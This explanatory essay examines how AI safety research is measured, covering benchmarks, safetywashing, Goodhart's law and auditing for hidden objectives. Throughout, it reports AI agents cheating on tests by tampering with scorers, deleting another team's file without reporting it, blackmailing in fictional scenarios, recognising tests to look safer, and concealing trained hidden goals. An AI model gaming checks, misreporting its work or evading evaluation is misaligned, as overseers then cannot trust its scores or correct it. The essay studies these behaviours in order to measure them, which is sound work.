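# How AI organisations measure safety research, and how those measures affect the balance with product goals

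## What counts as progress in AI safety research?

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims and follow the limits its developers intend. It also includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer), oversight (ways for people to check what AI systems do) and safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The companies that build the most advanced models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do both kinds of research using the same budgets, engineers and chips.

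Whoever divides those resources would like to know what each kind of research is achieving. Capabilities researchers have fairly good ways to measure this. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes how his colleagues in other parts of machine learning explain their jobs. People who design model architectures want lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. People who work on efficiency want a system to do more work per second. People who write reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a model by rewarding success, want a higher average reward in standard test environments. These numbers are imperfect, but researchers in each field agree that improving theirs probably counts as progress. Alignment has no such number, and Marks admits that he and his fellow alignment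 researchers lack a clear idea of their job and cannot tell whether their methods succeed.

### Where the field ends, and who wants to measure it

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think most researchers would probably agree if asked, but in practice many reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. A definition limited to "serious harm" is narrower than theirs and closer to what AI companies usually have in mind.

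The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, offers a second working definition. In *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. It excludes papers that make AI more accurate or efficient in general, even though accuracy has some bearing on reliability. Without that exclusion, nearly all machine learning research could count as safety research.

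Both definitions classify research by its purpose, so a project can clearly count as safety research and still achieve nothing. Counting safety projects therefore does not show whether anyone is safer.

Companies, funders and non-profit evaluators all need a better measure of progress than a count of projects. Companies have to decide whether a model is fit to release, and they publish test results to support the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment, as well as the model's abilities. Funders have to choose between research programmes, and Marks complains that nobody can show which of the main approaches to alignment are working, so people argue and defer to a few prominent thinkers. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, want measures they can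 apply across companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out plans to measure how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI, and to track unintended behaviour over time.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, some of which now run their own AI safety or security institutes. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but if it waits for firm evidence, the harm may come first. More than 100 experts contributed to this survey of the science, and its advisers included nominees from over 30 countries.

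### Five kinds of measure

The measures now in use fall into five kinds: inputs, outputs, test scores, expert judgement and incidents.

Inputs are the resources an organisation devotes to safety, chiefly staff and compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models). Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Compute allocation is also one of the three figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal for letting the public see how fast AI companies are moving. An honestly calculated input figure is hard to dispute, but it measures only effort, so a team that doubled its compute and discovered nothing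 would still score twice as high.

Outputs are what the research produces, such as papers and software tools. To count papers, ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules that roughly reproduced their judgements, trained a classifier on the results and ran it over every English-language AI article in a large academic database. ETO asks readers to treat the totals as estimates, because reasonable people would disagree about which papers count as safety research. The larger problem is that a count gives a paper nobody reads the same weight as one that changes how every company trains its models.

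Test scores usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or methods. A common safety score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, take the published refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, as an example. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Both look respectable. But users make some requests far more often than others, so Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

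$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{how common such requests are}$$

In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of the total and requests for sexual content about 5.9%. The formula gives roughly 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries, against about 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper's table gives about 1,200 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) A sevenfold difference in failures on the test therefore becomes a roughly 800-fold difference in use. This comparison doesn't account for which kind of failure does more damage. The correction assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, which nobody has shown.

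Expert judgement means asking people who know the field. The forum post *Safety timelines* contains a proposal for doing this formally. Fifteen recognised experts look at a suggested solution to alignment. Each gives a probability $p_i$ that a transformative AI built with it would increase human flourishing, if someone released it within five years and nobody used it maliciously. The solution passes if

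$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} p_i \ge 0.75$$

or, for a stricter test, 0.85 or 0.95. This at least asks about the thing people care about. It also averages away dissent: fourteen experts at 90% and one at 5% come out at about 84%, which clears the lowest bar comfortably, and the one may have noticed something.

Incidents are recorded cases of things going wrong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an incident report of 13 November 2026 on AI agents that tried to exploit the research group's website while another organisation was evaluating their alignment. The report covers three events in October. An incident is stronger evidence than a test score because it happened outside the test. A count of incidents is less reliable because it rises when people look harder, so a company that starts searching its logs properly may appear to have become more dangerous.

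### Why safety is harder to score than capability

A company can test whether its model writes working software by running what the model produces. But the harms that worry safety researchers most, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a system that escapes its developers' control, have not happened, so there is no record of them to check predictions against. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, and they have decades of failures to calibrate them with. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

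Without a record, test designers test for dangers that somebody has already described. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test for known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate, and two are designed to find dangers that nobody had foreseen.

Good test results also do not carry over reliably to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is mostly not a problem for arithmetic tests.

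Safety is also partly a value judgement. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-5 wins on a capability test, but a reviewer might reasonably prefer GPT-2 on safety because it is too weak to help design a weapon. The same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, and measurement cannot settle how much public risk to accept in order to help students. Benchmark designers mostly avoid this question. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. Companies must decide how much risk to accept, but Bengio and colleagues find no established way for anyone to check that decision before a release.

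Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes success in safety as powerful AI that people can develop and deploy "without severe, irreversible harms". Success by that definition is the absence of such harms, but a year without them can result from either good work or good luck.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, which almost anyone would call intolerable, three years would still pass without one about 86% of the time ($0.95^3 \approx 0.857$). If the chance were 0.1% a year, three years would pass without one 99.7% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore, after three years without a catastrophe, still see about a 46% chance that the 5% figure is correct. The record is more useful for measuring frequent, minor failures, because there are enough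 cases to count, but it provides almost no information about rare catastrophes until it is too late to be useful.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It later found that it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models to provide feedback, where the filters against bioweapons questions were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the February risk as low, one step above very low. The change is small, but it corrects a mistake in the original assessment that the absence of incidents had not revealed.

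### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Since nobody can measure safety directly, every one of the five kinds of measure is a proxy: something measurable that stands in for what one cares about but cannot measure directly. Proxies are ordinary and often harmless. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning. The difficulty starts when people have a reason to raise the number. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. (The reward can equally be for lowering it, if low is good.)

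The number of harmless requests a chatbot refuses can be a good measure of over-caution until a bonus depends on it. Suppose a company's chatbot won't explain how to kill weeds because the question contains the word "kill". It refuses 80 of the 1,000 harmless requests in a test set, and management promises the team a bonus for getting that below 20. The team could spend three months teaching the model to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. It could instead loosen the filter in an afternoon. That would cut refusals of harmless requests to 15, but it would also raise the number of dangerous requests the chatbot answers from 30 in 1,000 to 150, which doesn't affect the bonus. Or the team could train the chatbot to reply with a friendly paragraph containing no information, which the scoring script wouldn't count as a refusal. Management would see the same improvement in all three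 cases.

Scoring the chatbot on dangerous requests as well helps, but the team can still tune it to the particular requests on the list. The test score is also only a proxy for how the model behaves with real users, which is itself a proxy for harm in the world. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. A score may also rise simply because the model has become more capable.

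Goodhart's law is a tendency, and it seems to cause little trouble in some fields. Marks observes that researchers who train language models do not spend their time looking for ways to cheat at perplexity, even though they probably could. One likely reason is that they would be found out, since a model that scores well on perplexity but has no other merits will disappoint its users within weeks. But if a safety method only looks good, its flaws may go undetected until somebody needs it to work.

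Marks would still like alignment to have numbers of that kind. A commenter on his post strongly disagreed, arguing that great science produces new concepts that nobody can score on the old scale, and that chasing numbers led machine learning researchers to build systems they do not understand. Marks replied that a real insight lets you solve a problem that no one else can, as atomic physicists showed in 1945. That seems right, but it requires a problem whose solution everybody can recognise, which was unusually easy with the atomic bomb. Safety researchers rarely get results that clear, while product teams can usually point to this week's user numbers.

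Any measure of safety research raises two questions. The first is whether it tracks safety, meaning that the number would get worse if the danger grew. The second is what it leads people to do once their budget, bonus or release date depends on it.

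## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A company can raise its scores on many safety benchmarks without doing any safety research, because larger and better-trained models tend to score higher on them. If the company then advertises this gain in general capability as progress on safety, it is safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about half of safety benchmarks make this possible.

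### Separating safety from general ability

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.

Next they applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then model $i$ gets

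$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. A model that did well on one of the 12 tests usually did well on the others.

Finally they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scoring so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

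$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s place in the capability ranking and its place in the safety ranking. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give something near 0.

Here is the whole procedure with five invented models and two capability tests. (With only two tests that rise together, the weights come out equal, so the capability score is just the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$.)

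| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | −1.93 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 65 | −0.73 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 60 | −0.47 | 42 | 88 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 1.20 | 60 | 62 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 1.93 | 71 | 60 |

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, $\sum d_i^2 = 24$ and $\rho = -0.2$.

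Suppose one company made all five models, and released C last year and E this year. It can honestly announce that its truthfulness score has risen from 42 to 71, but the score might have risen just as much if the company had closed its safety team and bought more chips. Its jailbreak score has fallen from 88 to 60, which more chips probably won't fix.

### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues decided what counts as a high correlation by looking at pairs of capability benchmarks, which correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark with a correlation near that level is about as closely related to the capability tests as they are to one another. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low.

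| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
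| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | *lacking* knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

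These figures are dated. The models included Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x22B, which are no longer advanced, and a benchmark's correlation can change as developers change their training methods.

More capable models scored better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise what is wrong, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether they avoid it in games. The "alignment" benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability because people prefer clever assistants. The WMDP result is almost inevitable, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology too.

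Small choices in scoring can decide which group a benchmark falls into. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues scored it in two ways on the same questions. One of them, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. The other, root-mean-square calibration error, did so at only 20.1%. The Brier score is a sum of two parts, written here with $c$ for the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ for how often it is right when it states that confidence:

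$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A lower Brier score is better. If one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the score is zero for each. The other part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so anyone who used the Brier score to compare their calibration would wrongly conclude that the more accurate model was better calibrated.

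Companies have made this kind of mistake in public. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text does not say, and a second set where the text contains the answer. The second set is mainly a reading test, which the designers included for comparison. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on this second set as a safety metric.

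### What a high correlation is a reason to do

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and that researchers prefer measures that do not rise with scale. They argue that companies will build more capable models anyway, for commercial reasons, so safety researchers would do better to spend their limited effort on problems that persist or grow as models become more capable.

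A safety property that improves with capability is still real. If a more capable chatbot gives fewer patients the wrong dose of a drug, those patients are safer, even if the safety team had nothing to do with it. Ren and colleagues accept this. They write that such a property will probably improve as models become more capable, and that researchers should therefore work on other problems. The correlation between safety scores and capability thus bears on where to direct research effort, not on whether models have become safer.

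But they go too far in saying that a high correlation indicates a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". Tall people tend to be heavy, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The companies with the most chips may also have done the most safety training, which would produce a high correlation even on a perfect safety benchmark.

The objection applies only to the property a benchmark measures, not to the model as a whole. The same rise in capability that improved truthfulness in 2024 also increased knowledge useful for weapons. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned at random would have a low correlation too.

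A simpler remedy is to keep the model fixed and compare its scores with and without a given safety technique. General capability then cannot explain much of the difference. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a norm would last. They cite research on recognising corrupted images, where early metrics controlled for capability but later researchers gradually stopped using them. That is a good reason to distrust published leaderboards, but a company can still use the comparison to test whether its own safety team's method works.

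### Later checks

Other researchers have since repeated parts of the analysis on newer models, and the first step holds up well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a set of frontier models.

Two of the supposed safety benchmarks have also since been used to measure general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily AI agents take unsafe actions, uses ratings from Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena) for this purpose, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA.

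The link between capability and safety is much less settled. *PropensityBench* shows a correlation of only about 0.10. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and their results varied with the behaviour and the set of models. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were *more* likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). When the set was enlarged to 40 models, this correlation weakened to −0.16, and the one for resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The margins of error are wide enough that both changes could be due to chance.

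Wang and colleagues also describe how a small sample nearly misled them. With seven models, two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The five invented models above are even less reliable, because ranking them at random would produce a correlation of 0.9 or higher one time in 24. The 26 chat models of 2024 were a better sample, but several came from the same developer, so they amount to fewer than 26 independent cases.

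Another way to check a safety benchmark is to see whether it agrees with other benchmarks with the same label. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this for 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, using 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, contributed more to the agreement between two benchmarks than a shared purpose did. Accuracy on BBQ behaved more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests, which fits the 2024 result. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

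Disagreement does not show that either benchmark is wrong, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. The same is true of "safety". Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), borrowed a technique from human exams. They treated each benchmark question as an exam question and estimated the chance that a model would give the safe answer:

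$$P(\text{safe answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability on that benchmark, $b$ is how hard the question is, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted this equation to eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors in the models' abilities. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and what they call contextual harm.

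Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Stricter models also tended to score worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Making a model stricter can therefore raise its score on one safety benchmark and lower it on another.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. Refusals get more weight. The index includes only harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This makes the score easier to defend, but it also means the score covers less of what people mean by safety.

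Without such a correction, a completely useless model can do well. R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and say which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines two things: what share of the unsafe records the model catches, and what share of its "unsafe" verdicts are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that says "unsafe" every time therefore catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

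$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69$$

Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models they tested.

A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores as safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the safest score of 18 models on that benchmark, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless R-Judge records as harmless. It was also the second worst at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on.

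### What the review of 210 benchmarks proposes

All these studies examine how scores on existing benchmarks relate, whereas Yu and colleagues examined what the benchmarks leave out. They coded each of their 210 benchmarks for which risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its score to real-world harm.

To assess coverage, they used a grid from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. The oddest gap is in "unknown knowns", problems that one group of researchers has documented but safety testers mostly ignore. Only five benchmarks fall into this category. An example is distribution shift, where a model performs worse in situations unlike its training data. Machine learning researchers have studied it for years, but usually as a performance problem.

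Yu and colleagues also object to how people report the results. Many benchmark designers describe the share of test prompts that a model fails as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, but that figure is only the failure rate on those prompts, and designers typically give no margin of error. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit account of their limitations.

Most of the ten remedies come from older branches of engineering. Designers should list a benchmark's blind spots, search for new failures with automated attacks and outside testers, and keep test questions out of training data. They should report uncertainty, combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and check scores against what happens once people use the model.

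This advice is sensible, and some of it is easy to follow. Listing blind spots, for example, takes an afternoon. Other parts need data that outsiders rarely have, such as how often real users make each kind of request. The advice on severity is also harder to follow than it sounds. If a designer weights failures only by how common the requests are, attempts to build a biological weapon will barely affect the score, because hardly anyone makes them. To give them more weight, the designer has to put a number on how much worse a pandemic is than an insult, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that number.

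### A current test of conduct

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, follows some of this advice. Its 17 benchmarks keep their questions private so that they stay out of training data, and several test what agents do rather than what models know. The reward hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. It runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

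*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models that cheated least is uncertain. But the margins are far too small to explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

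There is some sign that this ranking just follows capability, since newer models often do better than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. But newer models have usually had newer safety training as well, so this comparison can't show whether capability or training explains the improvement.

Other evidence suggests that the developer matters more than general capability. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, while Grok 4.7 did worse than all the downloadable models. If general capability were the main factor, we would also expect models to rank similarly on Gray Swan's other tests. But Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

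Wang and colleagues saw something similar in their older models. After they adjusted for capability, which developer made a model accounted for roughly a third of the variation in its ranking on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and for over half on jailbreaks. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AISI's researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and suspect that training methods matter instead.

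So the cheating rate probably measures something other than capability, which is what Ren and colleagues wanted from a safety benchmark, but twenty models from a handful of companies are too few to be sure. Cheating also complicates the comparison by distorting the capability scores, since a model that cheats often may look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may appear to have completed a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the test.

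Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### When models recognise the test

All of these scores rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does with real users. Researchers have growing reason to doubt this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that the ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt grows with model size.

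The effect on a safety score is easy to work out. Let $r$ be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as tests. Let $s_{\text{test}}$ be how often it behaves safely when it recognises one, and $s_{\text{use}}$ how often it does so the rest of the time. Then

$$\text{measured safety} = r\,s_{\text{test}} + (1-r)\,s_{\text{use}}$$

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% otherwise. It scores 89.5% if it recognises half of the test prompts. An otherwise identical successor that recognises 90% of them scores 97.1%. Both models still refuse only 80% of harmful requests from real users. The benchmark would show steady improvement with capability, and it would be wrong to defend that improvement as real.

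Those percentages are invented, and nobody has good values of $r$ for the models now in use. An internal difference between test prompts and ordinary prompts also does not prove that a model acts on it. The classifier might only be detecting the peculiar style of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models with downloadable weights, partly answers that doubt. The signals survived when the researchers rewrote the prompts, and the researchers could manipulate them by intervening on the models' internal activity. They warn that a benchmark can overstate how safely a model will act outside the test, and that safety claims based on a benchmark are misleading unless they specify which aspect of test recognition was measured.

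Testers can catch some of this from the answers alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, in some cases only on certain kinds of question, and then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of the selectively cautious models, using a threshold that would also flag one ordinary model in ten. A model that was more cautious on every question could still have a normal pattern of answers, so detecting it required earlier results from the same model. These models had been instructed to feign caution, and a model that did so without being told to might be harder to detect.

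## What do researchers use when there is no benchmark?

A benchmark needs an answer key, and nobody can write one for some of the most important safety questions. For example, no list of test items can settle whether a model has an aim that its developers don't know about, or whether it behaves well only because it expects to be graded. Researchers who study these questions have to use other methods, most of which take longer than running a benchmark and all of which rely more on judgement.

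### Planting a flaw and looking for it

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can check whether the others found it. Sam Marks and colleagues ran an early exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing the automated graders that score its answers in training, then trained it to conceal that aim. Three of the four auditing teams found it.

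Four teams are a small sample, and a bigger one is hard to get. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who include Marks, point out in *AuditBench* that human auditors need time to spare and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. The researchers therefore used an AI agent instead.

The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, and trained each copy to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to stop the models confessing, one more effective than the other. That made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

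The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. With 13 sets of tools, and 16 runs for each pairing of a model with a set of tools, this comes to about 11,600 investigations. Some of the results were:

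| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many passages of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the target to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A method that pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

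Two of these tools made the agent worse. Models that researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. With Petri, the agent tended to rely on the tool's reports and explore less for itself.

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour and how the model was trained. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. On that type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than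 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type is more like a model that has developed a flaw by accident.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. They come from brief training on one subject, and earlier research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues found that this changes a small, readable part of the model. A flaw that builds up over months of ordinary training may be spread much more widely. The investigator also knows that there is a flaw to find, and someone who knows what it is checks the investigator's ten guesses. Nobody can check an auditor's suspicions about a new product this way, and all of them may be wrong.

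Tests with planted flaws can also understate a method's ability, because most natural flaws haven't been deliberately trained to resist detection, and an agent gets no credit for noticing a genuine quirk of the original Llama. Still, failure in these tests is more informative than success. If a method regularly misses planted flaws, its users should not be much reassured when it finds nothing in a new model.

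### Giving each model a misconduct score

A company preparing to release a new model has no planted flaw to find, but it can use similar agents to look for unknown flaws. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The auditing exercise used an early version of Petri with 106 standard scenarios, so Petri's poor result there does not directly apply to the version Anthropic uses now.

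Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, explains how the company currently scores model behaviour. Its staff wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios, which include attempts at fraud, chances to sabotage safety work and routine office tasks. For each scenario, an investigator model sets up the situation, plays the user and sometimes fakes the results of actions taken by the model being tested. It can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it out of 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Each published score is an average over about 4,100 sessions.

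Rare disasters barely change an average of this kind. If the judge scores a harmless session 1 and the worst possible session 10, a model that behaved perfectly in all but four catastrophic sessions out of 4,100 would average about 1.009. Even if a model did nothing wrong in 4,100 independent sessions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400 (at 95% confidence), and in situations unlike the scenarios it could be anything. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

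Anthropic also warns that the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios are on the list. It uses them mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In July, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on the audit.

In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, used these comparisons to argue for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Leike had worried that reinforcement learning would turn language models into deceptive agents with aims of their own, and models from early 2025 seemed to confirm this. OpenAI's o3 often lied and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, so he wrote a worried internal memo. Over the next six months, companies did even more reinforcement learning,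 but the audit scores improved. Sonnet 4.5 scored better than Opus 4, Opus 4.5 scored better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

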